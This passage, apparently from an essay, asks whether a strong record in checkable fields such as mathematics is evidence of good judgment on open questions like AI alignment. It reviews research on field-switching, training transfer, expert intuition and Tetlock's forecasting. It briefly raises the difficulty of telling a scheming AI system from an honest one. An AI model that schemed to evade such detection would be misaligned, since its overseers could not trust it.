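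Reputation is a less likely explanation for people at the start of their careers, because few of them have a reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the distance between subjects by comparing the wording of published abstracts. Applicants who moved further had slightly lower undergraduate grades, so the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores, the rank of the applicant's university and other characteristics. After these adjustments, an applicant who moved an average distance was 0.8 percentage points less likely to get an offer, compared with an overall offer rate of 15%. Among students who enrolled,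 the same move was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time.

Xiang and colleagues found no clear link between the distance from students' old fields to their new ones and the number of papers they published or the citations those papers received. Students from distant fields were also no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort by citations, though one would expect them to be if changing fields were risky but occasionally led to great success. The few who were admitted did not do better than their classmates in these data, which suggests that admissions committees had not held them to a needlessly high standard.

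People who changed subjects took longer, but their early research was about as successful as that of students who had stayed. This is moderate evidence that general ability carries over to a new field. However, the people who switched had spent years studying the new field under supervisors who corrected them. Pauling's claims about cancer are closer to what worries Ballantyne, because Pauling made them confidently without a medical researcher's training.

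### Outsiders who solved the problem

Other studies have found outsiders doing better than insiders. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied InnoCentive, a company that posts other firms' scientific problems online and offers a prize for each solution. The firms' own laboratories had failed to solve most of the problems. Anyone could enter, and the firms judged the entries against criteria they had set in advance, without knowing who had sent them. Across 166 problems from 26 firms, 14,659 people read at least one full problem statement and 993 sent in a solution. The firms declared 49 problems (about 30%) solved and gave prizes to 59 people.

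Jeppesen and Lakhani found that solvers were more likely to win the further they judged a problem to be from their own field. They used a statistical model to correct for the fact that entrants chose whether to take part. They attribute the result to differences in how people represent a problem and search for an answer. In one case they cite, a physicist used principles from electromagnetism to solve a chemical engineering problem that had long held up a firm.

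Their historical precedent is the search for a way to determine longitude at sea. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable method. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, was sure the answer would come from astronomy. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, found the practical solution by building a timekeeper accurate enough to use on a ship. Newton was an expert in the relevant science and had perhaps the best record of anyone alive, but he was wrong about where to look. Parliament had specified how many degrees of error it would accept, and the error could be measured on a voyage, so the board didn't need to settle whose judgment was better.

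These results don't show that an outsider's answer is usually better than an insider's. The firms posted problems that their own specialists had failed to solve with the usual methods, and most entrants lost. Jeppesen and Lakhani say that any given new perspective is unlikely to help with a difficult problem, and that the method works because many people try.

Suppose an insider has a 10% chance of solving a problem in such a contest and an outsider has a 2% chance. If 100 outsiders try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With five insiders, it is only 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A firm that can recognise a correct solution should therefore invite the outsiders. But if nobody can check the answers, the firm has to pick one without knowing which is right, and the outsiders' greater number no longer helps. An outsider's answer picked at random is right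 2% of the time, while an insider's is right 10% of the time.

An AI system can easily produce a hundred answers, so it benefits even more than a crowd of people does from a way to check answers, at least if its answers differ enough. This may partly explain its success in mathematics.

Outsiders have also done well in ordinary research. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 12,935 elite life scientists by their funding, citations, patents and honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The economists compared the subfields where these stars had worked with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average according to the working-paper version. The additional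 papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They drew on different earlier research and often came from people who had not worked in the subfield before.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars used their influence over funding or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. This supports Smith's worry about groups of experts, because useful ideas had apparently been available for some time before anyone brought them into the field.

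Hill and colleagues' results seem to contradict these, but the studies compare different people. Hill's team averaged over everyone who moved, including those who moved because a subject was fashionable. The scientists who entered a subfield after its star died chose it, presumably because they had something to contribute. Many probably came from related fields, since the subfields were narrow parts of the life sciences. They could also test their ideas by experiment, and citations give some indication of whether other scientists found the results useful. The economists warn against applying their findings to sciences where researchers collaborate differently.

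So outsiders do best where somebody can check their proposals. Smith's examples mostly fit this pattern. Elections tested Silver's forecasts, and laboratories can compare the protein structures that Google's AlphaFold predicts with measured ones. But the pattern exists partly because people learn about successes through checks. If an outsider answered an uncheckable question correctly, nobody could count it as a success. Pauling's and Mullis's mistakes are likewise known because trials and death rates exposed them. The record therefore shows that outsiders' known successes depended on checks that uncheckable questions lack, but not that outsiders do badly on those questions.

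### Better than whom?

An outsider's judgment can be worse than a specialist's and still much better than a layperson's. In a 1991 experiment that Ballantyne describes, the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students fragmentary and inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution, and asked them to explain what had happened. The historians asked who had written each document and why, while the students relied on their own experience. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects did better than the students.

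The historians' habit of questioning witnesses was useful for any period, so these outsiders were still fairly close to their own field. But the same ranking is probably common. A brilliant mathematician who spends a month on alignment will probably reason about it better than a person picked at random, and may still reason about it worse than someone who has studied it for ten years. Evidence that the mathematician does better than the random person is easy to mistake for evidence that they do at least as well as the specialist.

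Whether an AI system's judgment should be compared with that of experts or laypeople depends on who would otherwise decide. If alignment researchers would, deferring to the system improves the decision only if its judgment is better than theirs. If a company's executives would decide alone, a system with better judgment than a layperson could already help them. The researchers' advantage over laypeople may also be small, because they have worked for a few decades on questions that mostly remain open, while American historians have a large body of settled results to learn from.

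### "Legible geniuses"

Alignment researchers have argued over whether great talent from other fields would help them. In the June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed that funders could not simply pay "legible geniuses" from elsewhere millions of dollars each and expect great alignment work in return. By a legible genius he means someone whose achievements others can easily recognise.

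Yudkowsky's main reason is that these people proved themselves in fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good, and they may not do equally great work without such feedback. He adds that they chose fields in which their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties of alignment lie, and neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. He concedes that very talented people who are young, interested and well read have a better chance of contributing than someone off the street, but this is again a comparison with laypeople.

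Yudkowsky's point about feedback is plausible. A mathematician finds out within days or months that a proof has a gap, and learns which of her hunches to trust. A model that has practised on automatically graded problems has had far more feedback than she has, so the point applies to it at least as strongly. But Yudkowsky gives no data on how experts perform after leaving their fields, and the studies of scientists who change fields suggest that they do less well but still contribute. Even the papers whose authors had moved furthest were hits 2.2% of the time.

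Yudkowsky would have somewhat more hope in a promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who had produced good alignment work. Like the longitude prize, this avoids having to predict who will succeed. But the Board of Longitude could measure a ship's position, whereas the judges of an alignment prize would often need judgment that he thinks very few people have.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, replied to the essay later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. One of his objections was that Yudkowsky infers how hard alignment is largely from his own experience of working on it. Society had put very little effort into the problem, and Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's institute would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. If he is right, the slow progress of a small group is weak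 evidence of what a larger number of talented newcomers could do. They might still fail, especially on questions that give them no feedback.

Yudkowsky's claim that newcomers can't tell good work from bad also presupposes that someone else can. He may be right that he sees difficulties others miss, but experienced alignment researchers disagree about which work is promising, and no test has shown whose judgment is best. A newcomer who rejects one group's views may be judging beyond their expertise, or may be showing that the group lacks the expertise it claims. An observer who can't assess the work has little way to tell which.

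No systematic study compares mathematicians and physicists who moved into alignment research with people who started there. One would be difficult because the field is so young that most of its senior members came from other fields. A few individual cases are suggestive. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, helped discover in 2020 that a language model's error falls in a regular way as developers add data, computing power and parameters. This was a major result about AI, though not about alignment, and other laboratories could test it by training more models. Scott Aaronson, a prominent theorist of quantum computing, joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on AI safety there for two years. His main project was a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector recognise its text. Anyone with the detector can measure how often it works.

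Both men did valuable work soon after entering a new field, so their ability wasn't confined to the old one. But they worked on problems where an experiment could show whether they had succeeded. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well either would judge whether a new system is safe enough to deploy. The same is true of an AI system that excels at similar work.

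## General ability and trained skill in people

A physicist who does well in AI research may succeed because of ability he had before he studied physics, or because of something he learned from studying it. If the first explanation is right, success in physics is a sign that someone will also be good at AI research. If the second is right, training in physics makes people better at AI research, which psychologists would call far transfer because the fields are so different. The first can be true when the second is false, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

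*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes a newspaper article that urged American high schools to teach Latin and Greek because students who had taken these languages scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admissions test. But students who choose Latin are probably brighter than those who don't, and schools that offer it probably have higher standards. The gap could be just as large if Latin taught nothing that the SAT measures. In that case, good marks in Latin could still predict good SAT scores, but taking up Latin wouldn't raise anyone's score.

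Anyone who relies on a record therefore needs to know what produced it. A record that came mostly from drilling, as in the earlier illustration, is evidence about other fields only if the effect of the drilling transfers to them.

### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how schoolchildren ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical notes apart. Every pair of rankings was positively correlated. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in tests as different as defining words, repeating digits backwards and imagining how an object would look from behind. To explain the pattern, Spearman proposed a general factor that contributes to performance on all these tasks. In a varied set of tests, this factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores.

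The general factor is a statistical summary, and it doesn't prove that one thing in the brain makes people good at everything. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise from many small, unrelated abilities. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, all equally important, and each test draws on 500 at random. Any two tests will then share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5, even though no ability contributes to every test.

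On both accounts, a good score on one test predicts a good score on another, but the accounts differ about tasks unlike those psychologists have tested. If Spearman was right, judgment on open questions probably draws on the general factor, as other hard thinking does. If Thomson was right, such judgment could use few of the small abilities that mathematics requires, and a mathematical record would be weak evidence of it.

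### What ability tests predict at work

The tests in these studies are all short and have known answers, so the correlations may not extend to work without an answer key. Job performance is a better comparison, because supervisors usually have to judge it by opinion. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of research and estimated that general mental ability and job performance correlate at 0.51. If that is right, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers will be the better worker about 67% of the time. Their estimates rose with job complexity, from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work.

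According to Sackett (2023), the uncorrected correlation is 0.28, and two corrections raise it to 0.51. The first is for error in the supervisors' ratings. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers have a correlation of only 0.6, for example, the estimate rises to 0.28/√0.6, or about 0.36.

The second correction is for restriction of range. An employer has ratings only for the people it hired. If it hired those with the best scores, the scores of its staff vary less than those of all applicants, which makes the correlation among staff smaller. Let r be the correlation among staff, and let u be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of staff scores. The estimated correlation among applicants is

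ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

With r = 0.36 and u = 1.5, this comes to about 0.50, which is close to Schmidt and Hunter's estimate.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that earlier researchers had overdone the second correction. In many studies, the test-takers already had the job and had been hired on other grounds, so hiring had probably narrowed the range of their scores only a little. Earlier reviews still corrected these studies as heavily as those in which employers had hired by test score. Without the excess correction, the estimate fell to about 0.31. A later analysis of 21st-century studies, also led by Sackett, put it at 0.22. Of two workers, the one with the higher score is the better worker about 60% of the time if the correlation is 0.31, and about 57% of the time if it is 0.22.

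Other specialists reject the revision. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting studies of existing employees and denies that the true correlation is much lower than psychologists had thought. Employers who never use ability tests may still hire people for their degrees or quick answers, which also narrows the range of ability among staff, so the true figure may be somewhat above 0.31. But the large correction behind 0.51 needs information about rejected applicants that most studies don't have, so the lower estimate seems safer.

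Even a correlation of 0.31 is useful to an employer with many applicants. It is also evidence that general ability matters in work that people can grade only by opinion, although supervisors may partly be rating how clever someone sounds. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, from SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychologists, reports that after the revision ability tests may no longer be the best single predictor, and that structured interviews may be better. In these interviews, every applicant answers the same questions about the job and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale.

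### Gifted at thirteen

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides evidence about people of much higher ability. In the 1970s, researchers in the United States gave 13-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, which is meant for students about four years older, to find those with exceptional mathematical ability. Most had not yet studied much of the mathematics on the test, so a high score probably depended more on reasoning than on practice.

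*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed up 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning about four decades later. By then, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books, and obtained 681 patents. These achievements far exceed what one would expect from people picked at random.

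Many mathematically precocious young people later succeeded outside mathematics and science. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) mentions administration, law, medicine and the social sciences. A mathematics test at 13 doesn't teach the skills these careers need, so success in them is evidence that the test measured something general.

However, the children may also have had advantages unrelated to their ability, such as educated parents and good schools, and comparing them with the general population doesn't control for these. More than nine in ten had not become tenured professors, top executives or lawyers at major firms. And a successful career isn't the same as sound judgment. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who rises to the top?*, tracked 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before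 they were 13. By 38, many of them had responsibility for critical decisions, which shows that other people trusted their judgment, but not how good their decisions were.

The same 320 people show how closely two abilities can go together. The Fordham Institute's *Who Rises to the Top?*, a summary of the study, reports that 94% of them were in the top 1% even on the weaker of their two scores. If mathematical and verbal scores had a correlation of 0.7, only about 73% of people who scored at the 1-in-10,000 level on one would be in the top 1% on the other. The talent search probably explains some of the difference, because children usually had to do very well on an ordinary school test before they could take part.

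Although they were very good with both mathematics and words, they tended to choose fields that matched their greater strength. Those who were better at mathematics more often went into computing and engineering, and those who were better with words more often went into the social sciences. The apparent link between talent and field is therefore partly a matter of choice, and few people with the strongest mathematical records have tested themselves in work that depends mainly on other abilities.

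### Training that stays in its field

Plato wanted leading statesmen to study arithmetic because he believed it made even dull people quicker at other things. European schools later taught Latin for a similar reason. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in 1901. In one experiment, they had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles and then asked them to estimate areas of other sizes and shapes. The practice helped much less with the new shapes than with the old ones. Thorndike concluded that training the mind means developing "thousands of particular independent capacities".

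Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that training in one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues give an example in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). Learning analytic geometry, which describes shapes with equations, should help a student learn calculus because the subjects overlap, but there is no clear reason why learning Latin sentence structure should.

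A skill can be narrow even when it looks like a general ability. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. With pieces placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that the master did well on real positions because he recognised groups of pieces he had seen in thousands of games, not because his memory was exceptional in general. Random boards contained few of these groups. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because even these contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

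Chess also shows how a correlation can exist without transfer. A 2016 meta-analysis of many studies found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning with unfamiliar problems, so good players tend to be somewhat better reasoners. If chess lessons caused the better reasoning, they should also improve children's results in other subjects.

Sala and colleagues pooled meta-analyses of chess lessons, music lessons, video games and exercises for working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Their data covered 332 samples with almost 22,000 people. On tasks far from the training, trained groups improved by an average of 0.12 standard deviations more than control groups, or about 2 points on an IQ scale. But many of the control groups did nothing demanding, so the trained groups may have improved because they expected to or because they enjoyed the attention.

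In studies with active controls, where the comparison group did some other demanding activity for the same purpose, the average advantage fell to 0.04. It fell from 0.13 to 0.05 for chess lessons, although only three chess studies had active controls, and from 0.19 to 0.03 for music lessons. After Sala and colleagues also corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the overall average was 0.00. Transfer to similar tasks was larger. Working-memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.24 in studies with active controls, and by 0.19 after the correction for publication bias.

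The corrected estimate is exactly zero partly because Sala and colleagues generally used the estimate closest to zero when their tests found no clear effect. *Near and far transfer* criticises a later analysis of music lessons by Sala and his co-author Fernand Gobet for leaving out results on similar tasks for the music groups but keeping them for the control groups. Its reanalysis finds a significant benefit. But the effect in the earlier analysis was very small, at 0.04, even before any correction for publication bias.

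A more serious limitation is that most of the programmes lasted weeks or months, whereas experts train for years. Sala and colleagues argue that if years of school have only a small effect on general ability, a short course can hardly have a large one. But the effect of school may not be so small. A 2018 meta-analysis that they cite, by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, found that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. Psychologists still dispute whether schooling raises general ability or only some of the specific skills that IQ tests measure.

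### Psychology students and chemistry students

Lehman and colleagues studied longer training and got a different result. They gave a reasoning test to new graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, and tested many of them again two years later. Some questions were about scientific studies and others about everyday life. In one everyday question, students had to choose the best explanation for a pattern in baseball batting averages. A player's batting average is the share of his official attempts that produce a hit. After two weeks of the season, the leading player typically has an average of about .450, but at the time of the study, the official major-league records listed nobody who had finished a season with one that high.

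Four of the five answers gave a cause, such as that a player with a high average might feel more stress, or that pitchers might improve during the season or try harder against him. The correct answer was that a high average at the start may just be luck. Suppose 200 players all have a true average of .300 and have each had 50 attempts after two weeks. Each has about a 1.2% chance of averaging at least .450, so two or three of them probably will, and newspapers will print their names. After 500 attempts, an average of .450 would be about seven standard deviations above the true one, so luck alone would practically never produce it.

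The other answers are tempting because each could be partly true. A student has to notice that the leader is the most extreme of many players and that two weeks is a small sample. Someone who compares 20 ways of training an AI model to be honest, with a short test of each, has the same problem. Some of the best method's lead is probably luck, so it will probably score lower in a longer test.

Another question described a city where crime had fallen by 12% under an unpopular police chief. The mayor claimed that the chief was competent, and the students had to pick the fact that would most weaken that claim. The answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. These cities are a control group, since they show what might have happened under another chief.

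Psychology students improved greatly on such statistical and methodological questions over the two years, and medical students improved substantially. Law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students in the social branches of psychology averaged 40.5% in the first year and 64.2% in the third. Chemistry students averaged 29.0% and 33.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students in the branches of psychology closest to natural science didn't improve either, though there were only 17 of them.

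Lehman and colleagues attribute the pattern to what students practise in each field. Psychologists constantly deal with small samples, varied people and causes that are hard to separate. Medical students learn how often a test gives a false alarm and whether a further test is worth its cost. Chemists mostly study causes that produce the same result every time, so they have "the luxury of not being confronted with messy problems". Their training, though no worse, gives them less practice with this kind of reasoning.

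Law students did improve on another kind of question, which asked what someone must check to find out whether a rule of the form "if p, then q" holds. Lawyers practise this kind of reasoning with permissions and obligations. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a whole course in formal logic didn't help people with such questions, but brief instruction about obligations did. Knowing a rule in the abstract may therefore be of little help to people who haven't learned to recognise where it applies.

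The studies are small. At Michigan, only 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students took both tests. Students also chose their own fields, and those who chose psychology might have improved more at this kind of reasoning whatever they had studied. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing who received a short training in the economic rules for weighing costs and benefits. The training affected both how people reasoned about everyday decisions and what they reported doing.

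These results are compatible with those of Sala and colleagues. Chess lessons would have to improve something as broad as reasoning or memory to help with school subjects. But the psychology students learned particular rules about evidence, and the same rules apply to questions about baseball and questions about patients. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the tasks shared an element even though their subjects were unrelated.

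If this explanation is right, some checkable fields teach more transferable skills than others. Pure mathematics resembles chemistry in this respect, because a valid proof leaves no uncertainty about its conclusion. Medical trials and machine-learning experiments give people practice with luck, misleading comparisons and results with several possible explanations, all of which matter when they judge whether a model is safe. But experts overwhelmingly agreed on the answers to the questions Lehman and colleagues asked. The students learned to recognise a known kind of mistake in a new setting, which is easier than judging an open question where experts disagree about what counts as a mistake.

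### Comparing the best with each other

The evidence from people moderately supports the second condition, that the ability behind a record is general. An outstanding mathematician is probably well above average at most other intellectual work, including work that nobody can grade exactly. Her record is better evidence of general ability if she did well before she had much training, or in several fields. If she succeeded mainly through long practice at one kind of problem, far less of her skill will carry over to other work, unless the practice taught her rules that the other work also needs.

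Restriction of range makes this general ability harder to see among top performers. Suppose mathematical performance and good judgment correlate at 0.5 in the whole population. Among the top 1% in mathematics, mathematical performance varies only about a third as much, so the correlation falls to about 0.18. Somebody who knows only these mathematicians might conclude that mathematical performance is almost unrelated to judgment, even though the group's average judgment would be 1.3 standard deviations above the population's. Stories about Nobel laureates with foolish opinions are misleading for the same reason, since they leave out everyone who never came close to winning.

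Lubinski (2020) argues that differences in ability clearly predict later achievement even within the top 1%, if researchers use hard enough tests and wait long enough to measure achievement. But a small correlation helps little in choosing between two people. A laboratory choosing between two Olympiad gold medallists for alignment research would learn little from comparing their scores, and probably more from asking both the same questions about the work.

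## Judgment where feedback is missing

Asking both medallists about the work helps only if the interviewers can tell good answers from bad. Interviewers can learn to recognise good programmers because they later see whose code works. But nobody finds out which candidates were right about an open alignment question, including the candidates themselves. If people acquire good judgment mainly by having their mistakes corrected, even very able people may have little of it on questions where their mistakes go uncorrected.

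### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached this problem with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions quickly by thinking of a single plan and mentally testing whether it would work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure as before. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked when people should trust such feelings, and found to their surprise that they mostly agreed.

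Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation reminds an expert of what happened in similar ones. This requires a regular environment, where things people can observe are reliably related to what happens next, and a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal unit, for example, could tell that some infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because infections produce early signs and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them. Stock traders also get plenty of practice and feedback, but they have little to learn from it, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

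Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave many of them the disease, which seemed to confirm his hunches.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled, because people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak. This is one reason the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine, all built on the same theory, could be so convincing.

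Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that whether professionals become reliable depends largely on their tasks. As Kahneman and Klein report, he found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The reliable experts tended to work on stable, recurring problems that they could break into parts, and they got feedback on their performance. The poor performers mostly had to predict human behaviour.

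General ability can't easily explain this division. Psychiatrists and court judges are on the list of poor performers, though they have usually passed harder academic selection than livestock judges. Ability may still explain why some psychiatrists are better than others.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. They add that professionals and observers both struggle to tell where someone's real expertise ends.

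### Mathematics, experiments and strategy

Mathematics meets both conditions very well, because the facts don't change and mathematicians discover faulty proofs. Sometimes they even learn that their broader hunches were wrong. In 1897, Franz Mertens conjectured that a certain sum always stays within a simple limit, and it did for every number anyone had tried. In 1985, two mathematicians proved that the sum eventually exceeds it.

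Experimental machine learning partly meets the conditions. A researcher soon learns to suspect that an implausibly good score comes from test questions that leaked into the training data, because she can check for them. She can also learn which methods usually improve a small model. But a slight improvement may be luck, and someone who runs each experiment only once will learn some false lessons. Also, a method that works on small models may fail on large ones, so a researcher can be very good at predicting her next experiment and still be bad at predicting how systems will behave several years from now.

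Alignment strategy, which includes deciding whether the evidence for a system's safety is good enough, is a much worse setting for developing sound judgment. Some signs may reliably distinguish a scheming system from an honest one, which would make the environment regular, but nobody has had a chance to learn them from systems more capable than people. The problem is also nearly unique, it concerns behaviour, and experts disagree about which evidence matters.

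The feedback that does arrive may be misleading. Suppose a company approves ten models and none of them causes a catastrophe. Its safety team will probably trust its own judgment more each time. But if the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their aims, the team would have seen the same results even if its judgment had been worthless, so, like the physician, it would have gained confidence but no skill.

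Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reach sound conclusions about something they have never done by reasoning deliberately. Nobody had landed on the Moon before July 1969, yet the engineers who thought it possible were right. They had divided the problem into parts they could calculate, test or rehearse. Alignment researchers can do some of this too, but they still have to judge which parts matter and whether a laboratory result will hold for a stronger system, and those judgments depend on untested intuitions.

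A good reputation is little evidence of good judgment. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. Those questions had known answers, and an undeserved reputation could last even longer in a field without them.

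### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing expert judgment in politics and economics, where feedback is usually slow and ambiguous, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, who answered questions inside and outside their own fields. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the number of predictions at about 28,000. WNYC's figure is more than 82,000, probably because each question had three possible outcomes and WNYC counts the probability of each separately.

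One question might ask whether a government would lose power, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination. Calibration here has the same meaning as in a safety assessment, and discrimination is good if the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Suppose a forecaster gives probability pₖ to nₖ of N events, a share oₖ of those events happen, and a share b of all N events happen. Then

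calibration error = Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²/N and discrimination = Σ nₖ(oₖ − b)²/N.

If half of 100 events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% has no calibration error, but also no discrimination. Another forecaster says 80% for half of the events and 20% for the rest, and the events happen at those rates. She also has no calibration error, but her discrimination is 0.09. If she rounds her forecasts to 100% and 0%, her discrimination stays at 0.09, but her calibration error rises to 0.04 because she claims to know more than she does. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that serious overconfidence was his major finding about the experts.

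On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. Experts were hardly more accurate in their own fields than in others. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that extra knowledge stops improving political forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper or magazine. They describe the value added by doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes as "disconcertingly close to zero".

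Collins points out that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than Tetlock's experts, and that the outsiders who came close to the specialists were mostly experts in other fields. The results therefore don't show that experts know no more than anyone else, though people often read them that way. Even Kahneman and Klein write that Tetlock's experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's test was too harsh. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, which helps a random guesser. The experts would have looked much better if he had also asked easy questions, such as whether the economy would grow by a million per cent.

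Tetlock's results are therefore some evidence that general ability matters. Educated people with little special knowledge of a subject did about as well as specialists and much better than students. But they matched the specialists more because neither group could do the task well than because they were very good at it.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters had been rushed. Still, the study is some evidence that specialist knowledge can help where feedback is slow.

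### Foxes and hedgehogs

How experts thought mattered more than their qualifications or politics. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one favourite theory everywhere and often called events certain or impossible. Those he called foxes combined several approaches and expressed more doubt. Foxes' forecasts had better calibration and discrimination, but even foxes rarely did better than the simple rule, and then only slightly.

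Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their forecast, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Collins reports that foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. If the evidence should have lowered a forecast from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 52% and a typical hedgehog to about 64%.

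But foxes did worse in an exercise that resembles much of the work on AI strategy. Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then divided the possibilities into detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, as they had for the simple question. They added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. Foxes were good at imagining how each scenario might happen, so they took too many of them seriously. When they adjusted their figures to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs. An open-minded strategist who imagines many ways an AI system could go wrong, and many ways people could stop it, may make the same mistake.

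### Forecasting tournaments

Later research is more encouraging about general ability. In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started a tournament in which university teams competed to best forecast world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed two years of data from the winning team. Its 743 forecasters had made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and before starting they took about two hours of tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

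Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, over all possible outcomes. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says 75% and is right scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time averages 0.32, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes as roughly the middle of the field. Someone who is always 93% confident and right 93% of the time would average about 0.13, close to the very best forecasters.

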